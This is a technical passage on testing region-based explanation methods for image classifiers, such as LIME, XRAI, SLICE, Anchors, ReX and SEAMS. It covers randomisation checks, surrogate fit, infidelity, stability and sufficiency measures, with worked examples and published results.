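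Copying scores to pixels also makes the result look more certain than it is. With 50 regions, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Treating 50,176 pixels as independent would give 0.0045 instead, so a chance correlation of 0.10 would seem highly significant. With only three regions, half of all possible rankings have a correlation of at least 0.50 with the original, so the example cannot provide strong evidence.

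Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the scores. It is 0.84 over the three regions because B's score is the largest in both cases. It is a useful addition to the rank correlation when many regions score close to zero, since the order of those regions may be mostly noise.

### Published results for LIME and XRAI

There seem to be few randomisation results for region methods. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME, KernelSHAP or XRAI, and the four studies below include no results for KernelSHAP.

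Teneggi and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers to detect crosses among coloured shapes, then randomised all its weights. They tested LIME, the Partition Explainer, their own h-Shap and three other methods. All six passed in that their maps degraded completely, but this judgement comes from looking at example maps. They report no similarity scores, and no repeated runs to show how much LIME's map changes by chance.

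Sriram and Conati tested LIME on a larger scale. They randomised one layer or block at a time in five networks trained on ImageNet, which produced 73 altered networks. They then compared the original and altered networks' maps for 900 pictures and defined sensitivity as 1 − SSIM, averaged over layers and pictures. A method passes if its sensitivity is at least 0.01, meaning an average SSIM of 0.99 or less. The threshold comes from research on image quality, in which people rated pictures with an SSIM above 0.99 as excellent copies.

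All seven methods, including guided backpropagation, passed the randomisation checks on all five networks. LIME's sensitivity was consistently high and reached the maximum of 1.0 on ResNet50. Sriram and Conati suggest that LIME's surrogate model may be especially sensitive to changes in the network, and call for further investigation.

The threshold makes this weak evidence for LIME. *SAM* (2020) reports that LIME's maps often change when only the random seed or the number of masked copies changes. Two runs on the same network could easily have an SSIM below 0.99, so LIME could pass without any change to the network. Sriram and Conati don't mention repeated runs or the segmentation in their description of the procedure. The maximum on ResNet50 is also inconclusive, because it means an average SSIM of zero, which blank maps from a nearly constant classifier would also produce.

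XRAI did much worse in a study of chest X-rays, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). Arun, Gaw and colleagues trained Inception v3 to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung) in one collection and pneumonia in another, then randomised the network in a cascade. A method passed if the SSIM between its original and final maps fell below a threshold, the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. The last column of the table compares XRAI's maps for two separately trained copies of the network.

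| Collection | Trained and random network | Threshold | Two trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.643 |
| Pneumonia | 0.723 | 0.646 | 0.836 |

XRAI failed the randomisation check on both collections. Randomising all the network's weights changed XRAI's pneumothorax maps less than training the network a second time did. Yet XRAI located disease better than the other seven methods, with an average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia. Using the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images as the map for every X-ray scored 0.142 and 0.465.

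Arun and colleagues conclude that XRAI doesn't respond to the learned weights. Their results are consistent with this, but the shared regions could also explain them. Their threshold comes from comparing maps of different X-rays, whose region borders lie in different places. The maps of the trained and random networks can share the borders drawn on one X-ray, so SSIM can stay above the threshold even if the region scores have changed completely. Shuffling XRAI's scores among the regions of each X-ray would show what SSIM to expect from the regions alone. XRAI also builds on integrated gradients, whose maps retain visible structure from the input image, so some of the similarity may be a real defect of the method.

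The thresholds make other results hard to interpret too. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed with 0.430, just below its threshold of 0.435, while plain gradients failed with 0.250, just above their threshold of 0.239. Guided backpropagation passed on both collections. These results differ from those of Adebayo and colleagues, and some of the margins are far smaller than the variation between images.

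In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, the same group (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) also tested XRAI on pneumonia X-rays with two other measures, Spearman's correlation between maps and the Dice score, which measures a map's overlap with the boxes that mark the disease. XRAI did not degrade significantly when they randomised the weights or retrained the network on randomly flipped labels. This result doesn't depend on SSIM, so it strengthens the case against XRAI. But a pixel-level rank correlation still gives large regions more weight, and the Dice score can stay the same if the segmentation keeps producing regions that fit the lungs.

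### A test for region scores

A suitable test keeps everything fixed except the weights, and compares one number per region.

1. **Segment the picture once.** Use the same regions for both networks. Schallner and colleagues found that the parts LIME selects vary strongly with the segmentation program, so a new segmentation would add a change that has nothing to do with the weights.
2. **Fix the remaining settings.** Explain the same class with the same fill, kernel and number of masked copies. If the program explains whichever class the random network prefers, the explanation may change because the question has changed.
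3. **Repeat the explanation of the trained network.** Use a new random seed each time and compute the average correlation between runs. This is the ceiling.
4. **Randomise the weights several times.** Explain each random network at least twice, again with new seeds.
5. **Compare the lists of region scores.** Report the rank correlation with signs, the Pearson correlation, and the average magnitude of the scores before rescaling.
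6. **Shuffle the scores among the regions.** The average correlation with the original scores is the floor.

The experiments in *GLIME* (2023) are a model for the third step. They use one picture from each of 100 ImageNet classes, fix the quickshift segmentation seed and run each explanation with ten different seeds. Any variation then comes from how the explanation is calculated, not from the regions. Sampling stability can also be a test in itself, but here it only shows how much change to expect when the network stays the same.

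The ceiling can change the conclusion. Suppose sampling noise makes A and C swap places in a third of runs on the unchanged classifier. Two runs agree completely in five cases out of nine and have a correlation of 0.50 in the other four, so the ceiling, which is their average correlation, is 0.78. The correlation of 0.50 in the ten-pixel example could then easily be noise.

*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* uses a similar ceiling and floor for heatmaps. The ceiling is the agreement between the maps from two halves of the study's 25 trained output layers. The floor is the agreement between a picture's map and the map of another picture of the same class. This kind of floor doesn't work for region scores, because another picture has different regions and there is no natural way to match them.

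A tester can express the result as the share of the possible change that took place:

(ceiling − correlation after randomisation) / (ceiling − floor)

In the document study from the previous section, repeated LIME runs had an average correlation of 0.432 with Quickshift and 0.975 with a 4 by 4 grid. If the correlation after randomisation were 0.40 and the floor 0, the share would be 0.07 with Quickshift and 0.59 with the grid. A correlation of 0.40 would therefore be good evidence of a change with the grid but almost no evidence with Quickshift. When the ceiling is close to the floor, the share is unstable, and the tester needs more masked copies before relying on it.

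Interpreting a low correlation requires the repeated runs on the random networks. If two runs on the same random network agree, the surrogate has found a consistent response that differs from the trained network's. If they disagree, the new scores are mostly noise, and the test shows only that the old pattern has disappeared. When region scores from different random networks agree more than shuffled scores do, the agreement must come from something the networks share, such as the picture, the fill or the architecture.

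LIME uses 1,000 copies of each picture per run, so ten runs on the trained network and two on each of five random ones take 20,000 queries per picture. Testing all 17 stages of a cascade would take far more, so it makes sense to start with complete randomisation. Pictures that combine two objects, like those of Yona and Greenfeld, are a good choice because the important regions can move from one object to the other when the network changes.

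### Comparing top-k sets

If an explanation returns only the top k regions, the tester can count how many regions appear both before and after randomisation. Two random sets of k out of d regions share k²/d regions on average, which is 0.5 for five regions out of 50. In that case, about 58 per cent of random pairs share no region, 7 per cent share two or more, and 0.5 per cent share three or more.

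If m is the number of shared regions, a score corrected for chance is

(m − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

The chance-corrected overlap is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. Three shared regions out of five give 0.56. As with full lists, the tester should compare this value with the value from repeated runs on the trained network. If those runs also share only three regions on average, the sets provide no evidence that randomisation changed anything.

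Counting pixels would again favour large regions. In the ten-pixel example with k = 2, the set changes from A and B to B and C. The two sets share one of the three regions that appear in either, but five of the ten pixels. The corrected score is −0.5 because one shared region is the smallest possible overlap between two sets of two regions chosen from three.

LIME usually displays only regions with positive scores, and a random network may give fewer than k of them, which makes the second set smaller. If the sets have k₁ and k₂ regions, the overlap expected by chance is k₁k₂/d, and the largest possible overlap is the size of the smaller set. These two values replace k²/d and k in the formula. If either set is empty, there is no overlap to measure, and the tester should report the empty explanation as a separate outcome.

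## Which tests need no order of pixels?

The randomisation check at the end of the previous section needs no order of pixels because it compares lists of region scores or sets of regions. Several tests that leave the classifier unchanged don't need one either. Testers can use region scores as predictions, compare repeated runs of a method, or hide and show a chosen set of regions as a whole. Region-wise insertion and deletion also need no order of pixels, but they ignore the sizes of the scores and need an order of regions, which some explanations don't provide.

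### Surrogate fit

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a linear model to the class scores of masked copies, so a tester can check how well that model predicts them. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the class score of copy i, ŷᵢ is the surrogate's prediction, ȳ is the weighted average class score and πᵢ is the copy's weight. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than always predicting ȳ has an R² of 0. If the surrogate does worse than that, R² is negative.

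*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) treats LIME's explanations as meaningful only if the surrogate approximates the original model. The study computes the surrogate's weighted fit for each picture, using 1,200 masked copies, and considers it when interpreting LIME's maps.

The tester should compute R² on new masked copies that the regression has not used. With 50 regions and 100 copies, a regression would reach an R² of about 0.5 on its own copies even if the class scores were pure noise. On new copies, the same surrogate would do worse than the plain average. Some researchers instead correct R² for the number of regions p and the number of copies n:

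adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

The corrected score averages zero for pure noise. But the correction assumes that the regression used the same p regions from the start, so the score is too high for a surrogate that first selected the best regions from a longer list. Testing the surrogate on new copies of the image avoids this problem but requires more classifier queries.

### Infidelity

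Shanklin and colleagues discuss a related measure, infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019. It compares the drop in the class score that the explanation predicts with the actual drop:

infidelity = E[ (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

For a region explanation, φ is the list of region scores, and I has a one for each region that the masked copy hides and a zero for every other region. s(x) is the class score for the original picture, and s(x − I) is the class score for the masked copy. E is the average over the copies, and lower values are better.

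In the ten-pixel picture, the region scores are 0.30 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.20 for C. For the copy that hides A and C, the predicted drop is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. The class score falls from 1.00 to 0.50, so the squared error is 0. The mixed-up scores from the previous section give A the score of B and C the score of A, so the predicted drop is 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 and the squared error is (0.80 − 0.50)² = 0.09. Infidelity therefore detects a mistake that the randomisation check misses.

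Infidelity depends on the scale of the scores, whereas deletion, insertion and any measure based on correlation do not. For the copy that hides the four regions of the dog photograph, the squared error is (0.55 − 0.70)² = 0.0225, and multiplying all the scores by ten raises it to 23.04.

Surrogate fit and infidelity can rank explanations differently. For example, for the classifier that returns 1 only if A, B and C are all visible, LIME with equal weights gives each region 0.25, and KernelSHAP gives each region 1/3.

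| Measure | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| R² over all eight pictures, equally weighted (higher is better) | 0.43 | −0.90 |
| Infidelity over the seven masked copies (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.24 |

LIME's regression minimises the error over all eight pictures, so it has the highest R² a linear model can reach here. But infidelity measures every drop from the true score of the original picture, and only KernelSHAP's surrogate matches that score.

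### Masks that cut through regions

A perfect fit on masks that hide whole regions gives no information about masks that hide only part of a region. The surrogate has an R² of 1 and an infidelity of 0 for both the concentrated and the even classifier, but hiding only B's first pixel lowers the class score by 0.50 for the concentrated classifier and by 0.10 for the even one.

Predicting the drop for this mask requires a rule for dividing the region scores among pixels. Splitting B's score equally among its five pixels predicts a drop of 0.10, which is right for the even classifier but gives a squared error of 0.16 for the concentrated one. Reading the pixel's value from the piecewise-constant map predicts 0.50, which is right for the concentrated classifier but gives a squared error of 0.16 for the even one. This second rule also predicts a drop of 2.50, five times B's score, when all of B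 is removed. A tester who uses masks that cut through regions therefore tests the added rule along with the region scores.

A good fit doesn't guarantee a useful order, even for whole regions. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, the segmentation with the highest R², 0.571, had an insertion score of only 0.179.

### Stability over repeated runs

The document study's consistency is one measure of stability. It averages the rank correlation ρ over all pairs of R runs with the same picture, segmentation and settings:

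stability = 2 / [R(R − 1)] · Σ ρ(run a, run b)

Rank correlation can miss changes of sign. A region whose score moves from 0.01 to −0.01 may keep its rank, although it now counts as evidence against the class.

Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, measured both kinds of variation. If p is the probability that a region's score is positive, its sign entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

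The sign entropy is 0 if the sign never changes and 1 if both signs are equally likely. If one sign has a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.29. Bora and colleagues subtract the average sign entropy from one, then multiply the result by the average agreement between rankings to get a single consistency score.

They measure this agreement with rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. At their setting, whether two runs agree on the first region determines 80 per cent of the score. If A and C swap places in the ten-pixel picture while B stays first, the overlap is 0.92. If A and B swap places instead, it is 0.20. Spearman's correlation is 0.50 in both cases.

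The method, also called SLICE, changes LIME in two ways. It fits the surrogate to 10,000 random resamples of the masked copies and discards regions whose scores change sign, repeating this until the remaining signs are stable. It also hides regions with a blur instead of setting their pixels to zero. For each picture and network, it picks the blur strength that gives the linear surrogate the highest adjusted R².

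Bora and colleagues tested SLICE on 50 pictures from each of two collections, with two networks and 20 runs. SLICE was more consistent than LIME in all but one of the 200 combinations of picture and network. The median advantage was between 0.60 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this advantage follows directly from the method, because SLICE discards the regions that would lower the score.

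Most of the improvement came from the blur. Adding the blur to region selection raised the median by 0.51 to 0.56, while adding region selection to the blur raised it by only 0.01 to 0.22. Bora and colleagues blur with a window of only 5 by 5 pixels, which removes fine detail but leaves large shapes recognisable. The effect of such a small change is easier for a linear model to estimate, but it differs from the effect of removing the region. A dog's head may be essential to the classifier but still score near zero because it is easy to recognise when slightly blurred.

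### SLICE's insertion and deletion tests

Bora and colleagues also ran insertion and deletion region by region, in two forms. One is the traditional area under the curve. The other adapts the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which earlier researchers had defined for deletion, and averages the change since the start of the test:

AOPC = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L) / (L + 1)

For deletion, Δₖ is the class score of the original picture minus the score after k steps. For insertion, it is the score after k steps minus the score of the fully blurred picture. Higher values are better for both, whereas lower is better for the traditional deletion score. Deleting B, A and C from the ten-pixel picture lowers the class score by a total of 0.50 after the first step, 0.80 after the second and 1.00 after the third, so the AOPC is 2.30 / 4 = 0.575. The AOPC for insertion is also 0.575. The traditional scores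 with equal steps are 0.40 for deletion and 0.60 for insertion.

With the same fill and equal steps, AOPC and the traditional area always rank two explanations of a picture in the same order. Yet LIME beat SLICE on insertion in 15 of the 200 combinations by AOPC and in 48 by the traditional area. The two tests must therefore have differed in more than the measure, such as in the fill or the width of the steps.

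SLICE did better than LIME in both forms of the test. The differences were statistically significant but very small, with a median advantage in AOPC between 0.001 and 0.01. The AOPC test used the kind of blur that SLICE was fitted with, while LIME was fitted with zeros, so the matching fill may account for some or all of this advantage. SLICE also took about four times as long as LIME. On the Inception v3 network, SLICE took 89 seconds per picture and LIME took 19.

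Later results make plain LIME look more stable. *Inpainting Insights* reports the agreement between ten runs on each of 100 pictures with a fixed segmentation, using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. LIME reached 0.889, LILI 0.852 and the older inpainting method LIME-G 0.723. But the measure covers only the ten regions with the largest average weights, while SLICE's sign entropy is an average over all regions. Regions with scores near zero change sign most easily, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

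### Stable scores can still be wrong

If one run gives a region a score of 0.30 and another gives it 0.50, at least one score is 0.10 or more away from the value LIME would reach with unlimited copies. Large differences between runs therefore show that the scores are imprecise. A program that ignored the classifier and always returned the same list would show no differences between runs, so small differences don't show that the scores are right.

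Practical comparisons also show that a method can do better on one of the two properties and worse on the other. LILI was slightly less stable than LIME but did better on the cropping test described in the section on masking. *SMILE* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP on the same network for CT scans. When only the regions marked as important stay visible, the probability of the predicted class falls by 36.4 per cent with LIME and by 48.1 per cent with SHAP, so LIME does better. But LIME's explanations are less robust, with a largest change of 0.48 after a small disturbance of the input, compared with 0.37 for SHAP.

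Explanations of models that don't use images can also be stable but fit the model poorly. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), LIME with a linear surrogate often has a stability close to 1 on tabular data, but its fit on California house prices is only 0.297. A surrogate that combines neural networks with decision trees reaches 0.960 on the same data. Averaging more runs of the linear surrogate would make its scores more precise, but it would still fit poorly because the house-price model isn't linear.

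### Anchors: precision and coverage

Measures of surrogate fit and infidelity can't be applied to an explanation without scores. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published two years after LIME, returns a rule instead of scores. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an extension of LIME that produces IF-THEN rules and uses the notion of coverage. The earlier example, that the answer stays "dog" as long as the head and chest are visible, is an IF-THEN rule.

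Two numbers describe such a rule:

precision = P(same answer as for the original | the rule's regions are visible)

coverage = P(the rule's regions are visible)

A tester can estimate both from randomly masked copies. For the ten-pixel picture, we can have the classifier output "dog" whenever the class score is at least 0.50 and make each region visible half the time.

| Regions that must be visible | Precision | Coverage |
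|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Anchors looks for a rule with high coverage among those whose precision reaches a target, such as 0.95. Here it would return the rule for B. The rule for A and C is equally reliable, but the two rules have no regions in common.

Coverage can be misleading for pictures. If every region is visible half the time, a rule that names k regions has a coverage of 1/2ᵏ, whatever their size. A rule that names one region that fills half the photograph has the same coverage as a rule that names one small patch. Testers should also report the area of the named regions.

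### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness at equal area

The two measurements of an unordered set, with only the set visible and with only the set hidden, are called sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues give the definitions, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text in 2020:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the set visible)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(only the set hidden)

Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because a sufficient set should preserve the class score, while comprehensiveness should be high. For the four regions of the dog photograph, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The names also vary between publications, and *SMILE*, for example, reports a measure of sufficiency as "fidelity".

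Large sets have an advantage on both measures, as the ten-pixel picture shows.

| Set | Pixels | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 7 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

An explanation that highlighted the entire picture would get the best possible result on both. Fixing the number of regions doesn't solve the problem, because regions differ in size. With the area fixed at five pixels, B ties with A and C together.

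In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) keep a fixed area of the image, the top 10 per cent of pixels according to each method. They replace the rest with values interpolated from the surroundings plus some noise, and record the probability of the class. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the class probability averaged 74.2 per cent with their own method, SEAMS, 56.4 per cent with the next best, DAVE, and 14.3 per cent with SmoothGrad.

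Testing at a fixed area can also lower the scores of small explanations. SEAMS adjusts a mask step by step, and more steps make the mask smaller. In a further experiment by Trędowicz and colleagues, SEAMS scored 79.6 per cent on this test after 50 steps but 73.1 per cent after 500. They attribute the drop to the smaller mask, which ranks fewer pixels. Similarly, if LIME's five regions cover 6 per cent of a photograph, a test at 10 per cent has to fill the remaining 4 per cent with regions that LIME didn't select.

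It is therefore better to test a region explanation at the area it already covers. If LIME's regions cover 6 per cent of the image, the tester can keep the top 6 per cent of pixels in each pixel map and compare the results. Random sets of regions with about the same total area show how much of the result comes from area alone.

### ReX: minimal sufficient sets

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a set of pixels that produces the classifier's original answer when only those pixels are visible, and that contains no smaller set that does the same. Because the definition depends on the answer and not the class score, a set can qualify even if its score is much lower than the full picture's.

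Finding such sets exactly is computationally intractable. Chockler and colleagues' program, ReX, approximates them in four steps.

1. It divides the picture into four random rectangles and runs the classifier on combinations of visible and hidden rectangles.
2. It gives each rectangle a degree of responsibility for the answer and subdivides the ones that matter, down to parts of fewer than ten pixels.
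3. It repeats this from 20 random divisions, by default, and averages the results into a map.
4. It uncovers pixels in the order of the map until the classifier gives its original answer.

ReX uses an order of pixels to find a set that is sufficient but may not be minimal. A tester can check the set without this order.

A set of regions can be minimal without being minimal in pixels. With the threshold of 0.50 from the Anchors example, the minimal sufficient sets of regions are B alone and A with C, and both cover five pixels. For the concentrated classifier, B's first pixel is sufficient on its own. For the even classifier, the smallest sufficient sets have four pixels, and there are ten of them, each made up of both pixels of A and two of B's five.

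Chockler and colleagues also applied the fourth step to the maps of other methods and compared how much of the picture each one needed. The table shows their averages for ResNet50 on ImageNet. They divided the insertion and deletion curves by the score of the original picture, so insertion can exceed 1.

| Method | Share of the picture needed | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.110 | 0.340 |
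| LIME | 6.5% | 0.987 | 0.331 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.647 | 0.098 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 0.255 | 0.265 |

The comparison adds single pixels, so LIME's 6.5 per cent depends partly on how the program orders tied pixels. Adding complete regions would avoid this but would usually make LIME's sets larger. The comparison also uses the extraction procedure that ReX was designed around.

KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion scores are nearly equal, as a random order's would be if both tests used the same fill. Chockler and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP may not suit images, but their use of default settings is a more likely reason. Pihlgren and Främling found almost no difference between LIME and KernelSHAP when both used the same regions and sampling.

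### Several explanations and a high deletion score

GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, has by far the best deletion score in the table but needs almost nine times as much of the picture as ReX. Chockler and colleagues argue that a low deletion score does not indicate a good explanation when a picture contains several sufficient sets. In their photograph of a starfish, ReX found four separate sets, each enough for the classifier to label the picture "starfish". Its map had a very good insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32, which looks poor. Deleting one of the four sets leaves the others visible, so the class score stays high for longer. A photograph of a bison with only one such set had a deletion score of 0.1.

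The ten-pixel picture shows why the two tests reward different sets. Hiding B alone doesn't change the classifier's answer, because A and C still reach the threshold together. To change it, we have to hide B together with A or C. An explanation scores well on insertion if it completes one sufficient set early, and on deletion if it quickly hides part of every sufficient set.

Chockler and colleagues conclude that a low deletion score reflects the classifier's behaviour on certain kinds of image, not the quality of an explanation. This is a good reason not to compare deletion scores between pictures, since deletion must damage four sets in the starfish picture to reach the bison's score. It is a weaker objection to comparing two explanations of the same picture, because the four sets are the same for both, and an explanation that includes part of each set early is informative about what the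 answer depends on. However, scattered pixels may also get better deletion scores because the speckled pictures confuse the network.

### SEAMS: enough evidence, but not the only evidence

Trędowicz and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from sufficiency. A pixel can have a large attribution because a small change to it strongly affects the output, even when other parts of the image repeat the same information. Pixels with small gradients may also be needed to preserve the prediction.

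SEAMS looks directly for a small area that preserves the output. It learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel by minimising

E‖g(masked picture) − g(original)‖² + λα

Here g is the output to preserve, such as the class probability, and α controls how much of the picture can stay visible. The factor λ sets the penalty for a large area. SEAMS fills the hidden parts with a mixture of a blurred and a strongly distorted copy of the picture.

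Trędowicz and colleagues computed masks for the transformer ViT-S/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny. Masks found for the same network from different random starts had an average overlap of about 0.6, measured as the shared area divided by the total area of both masks. The overlap between masks for different networks was only 0.13, although the two networks had nearly identical deletion scores, 0.257 and 0.258, and high insertion scores.

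The two networks thus seem to use different evidence for the same answers, so disagreement between their explanations doesn't mean that one is wrong. The overlap of 0.6 within a network also means that different masks may preserve the output about equally well. A SEAMS mask is therefore evidence that its pixels are enough, but not that the classifier needs them. Trędowicz and colleagues add that the masks are sufficient only together with the blurred and distorted content around them. With a plain grey fill, the same pixels might not be enough.

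### One model, three opposite rankings

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. They use an artificial model with four features that, like regions, can be present or absent. With all four present, the score is 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

| Scores given to features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
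|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best on one of the three measures. The model hasn't changed, and there is no measurement error, so more careful testing wouldn't remove the disagreement. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but when features 3 and 4 are removed together, it predicts a drop of 3 and the actual drop is 19. Its infidelity is 0 only because the test removes one feature at a time.

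Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement that an explanation be faithful doesn't determine how to test it. To justify a test, we have to specify which masked inputs to compare, what counts as a good result on each, and how to combine the results. These choices should follow from what the explanation claims and what people use it for.

Applied to region explanations, this gives a different test for each kind of output.

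| Output | Statement about the classifier | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Region scores | Hiding regions lowers the class score by the sum of their scores | Infidelity |
| Order of regions | Regions near the top have more effect | Region-wise insertion and deletion |
| Set of regions | These regions are enough for the answer | Sufficiency |
| Set of regions | The answer depends on these regions | Comprehensiveness |
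| Rule | The answer stays the same while these regions are visible | Precision, reported with coverage |

LIME's scores estimate average effects over heavily masked copies of a picture, not drops from the original. Surrogate fit on new copies masked in the same way tests these estimates more directly. Infidelity on lightly masked pictures is appropriate if readers use the scores to predict how the classifier's output will change when one or two regions disappear.

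The intended use can also determine which effects should count. Shanklin and colleagues discuss letters that tell US applicants why a lender refused them credit. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. A Shapley-based method assigns 2 to each joint factor, so a letter with two reasons mentions only late payments and inquiries. But correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the applicant needs to find errors in the record, the Shapley ranking leaves out the most useful entries. The ranking may still be right for dividing responsibility for the total.

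### Could a single measure be enough?

Researchers have good reasons to want a single measure. Without one, anyone can report whichever test favors their method, and readers can't rank two methods that win on different measures. Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith, which combines ten faithfulness measures into one framework for training an explanation method. Chockler and colleagues offer a single formal definition of an explanation, based on a theory of causation, but say there is no single best way to evaluate explanations.

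A single measure works for some classifiers. Suppose the region scores predict the drop in the class score to within an error ε for every combination of hidden regions. Showing only one set of regions means hiding all the others, so the scores predict both the sufficiency and the comprehensiveness of every set to within ε. If the scores predict a difference of more than 2ε between two sets, they rank those sets correctly. With ε = 0, as in the ten-pixel picture, the region scores determine the result of every whole-region test that uses the same fill.

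The tests can conflict when regions interact strongly and no list of scores predicts all the combinations well. In the document study, the surrogates fitted only moderately well at best, so a good result on one measure would be a poor substitute for the others. A high surrogate fit makes serious conflicts less likely but can't rule them out, because an average over a few hundred masked copies can hide large errors on the combination that a sufficiency test uses.
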